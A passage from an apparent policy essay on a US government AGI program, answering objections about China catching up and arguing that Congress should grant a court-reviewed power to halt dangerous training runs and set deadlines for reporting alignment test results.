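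American companies would keep building AI during the first stage, with far more money than the government is likely to provide, so the country would lose only whatever extra speed the program would have added. That is the reply to supporters of the commission's plan, who would object that China could use the delay to catch up. Evidence about China could also change the decision. Proof of a large Chinese AGI program would strengthen the case for spending more on security and defenses immediately, though it would not make an untested alignment method work.

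The more serious objection is that, if the shortest forecasts are right, AGI could arrive before the first stage's 18-month review ends. Congress should therefore give the government the power now, without waiting for the program's results, to halt a dangerous training run at any company. A lawful order would need a named official, a written reason and quick court review. The power should also cover the government's own project.

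Lawyers and officials could draft most of these additions within a few months. Nobody knows how long it will take to develop trustworthy alignment tests, so the law should set deadlines for reporting test results but not for achieving AGI.
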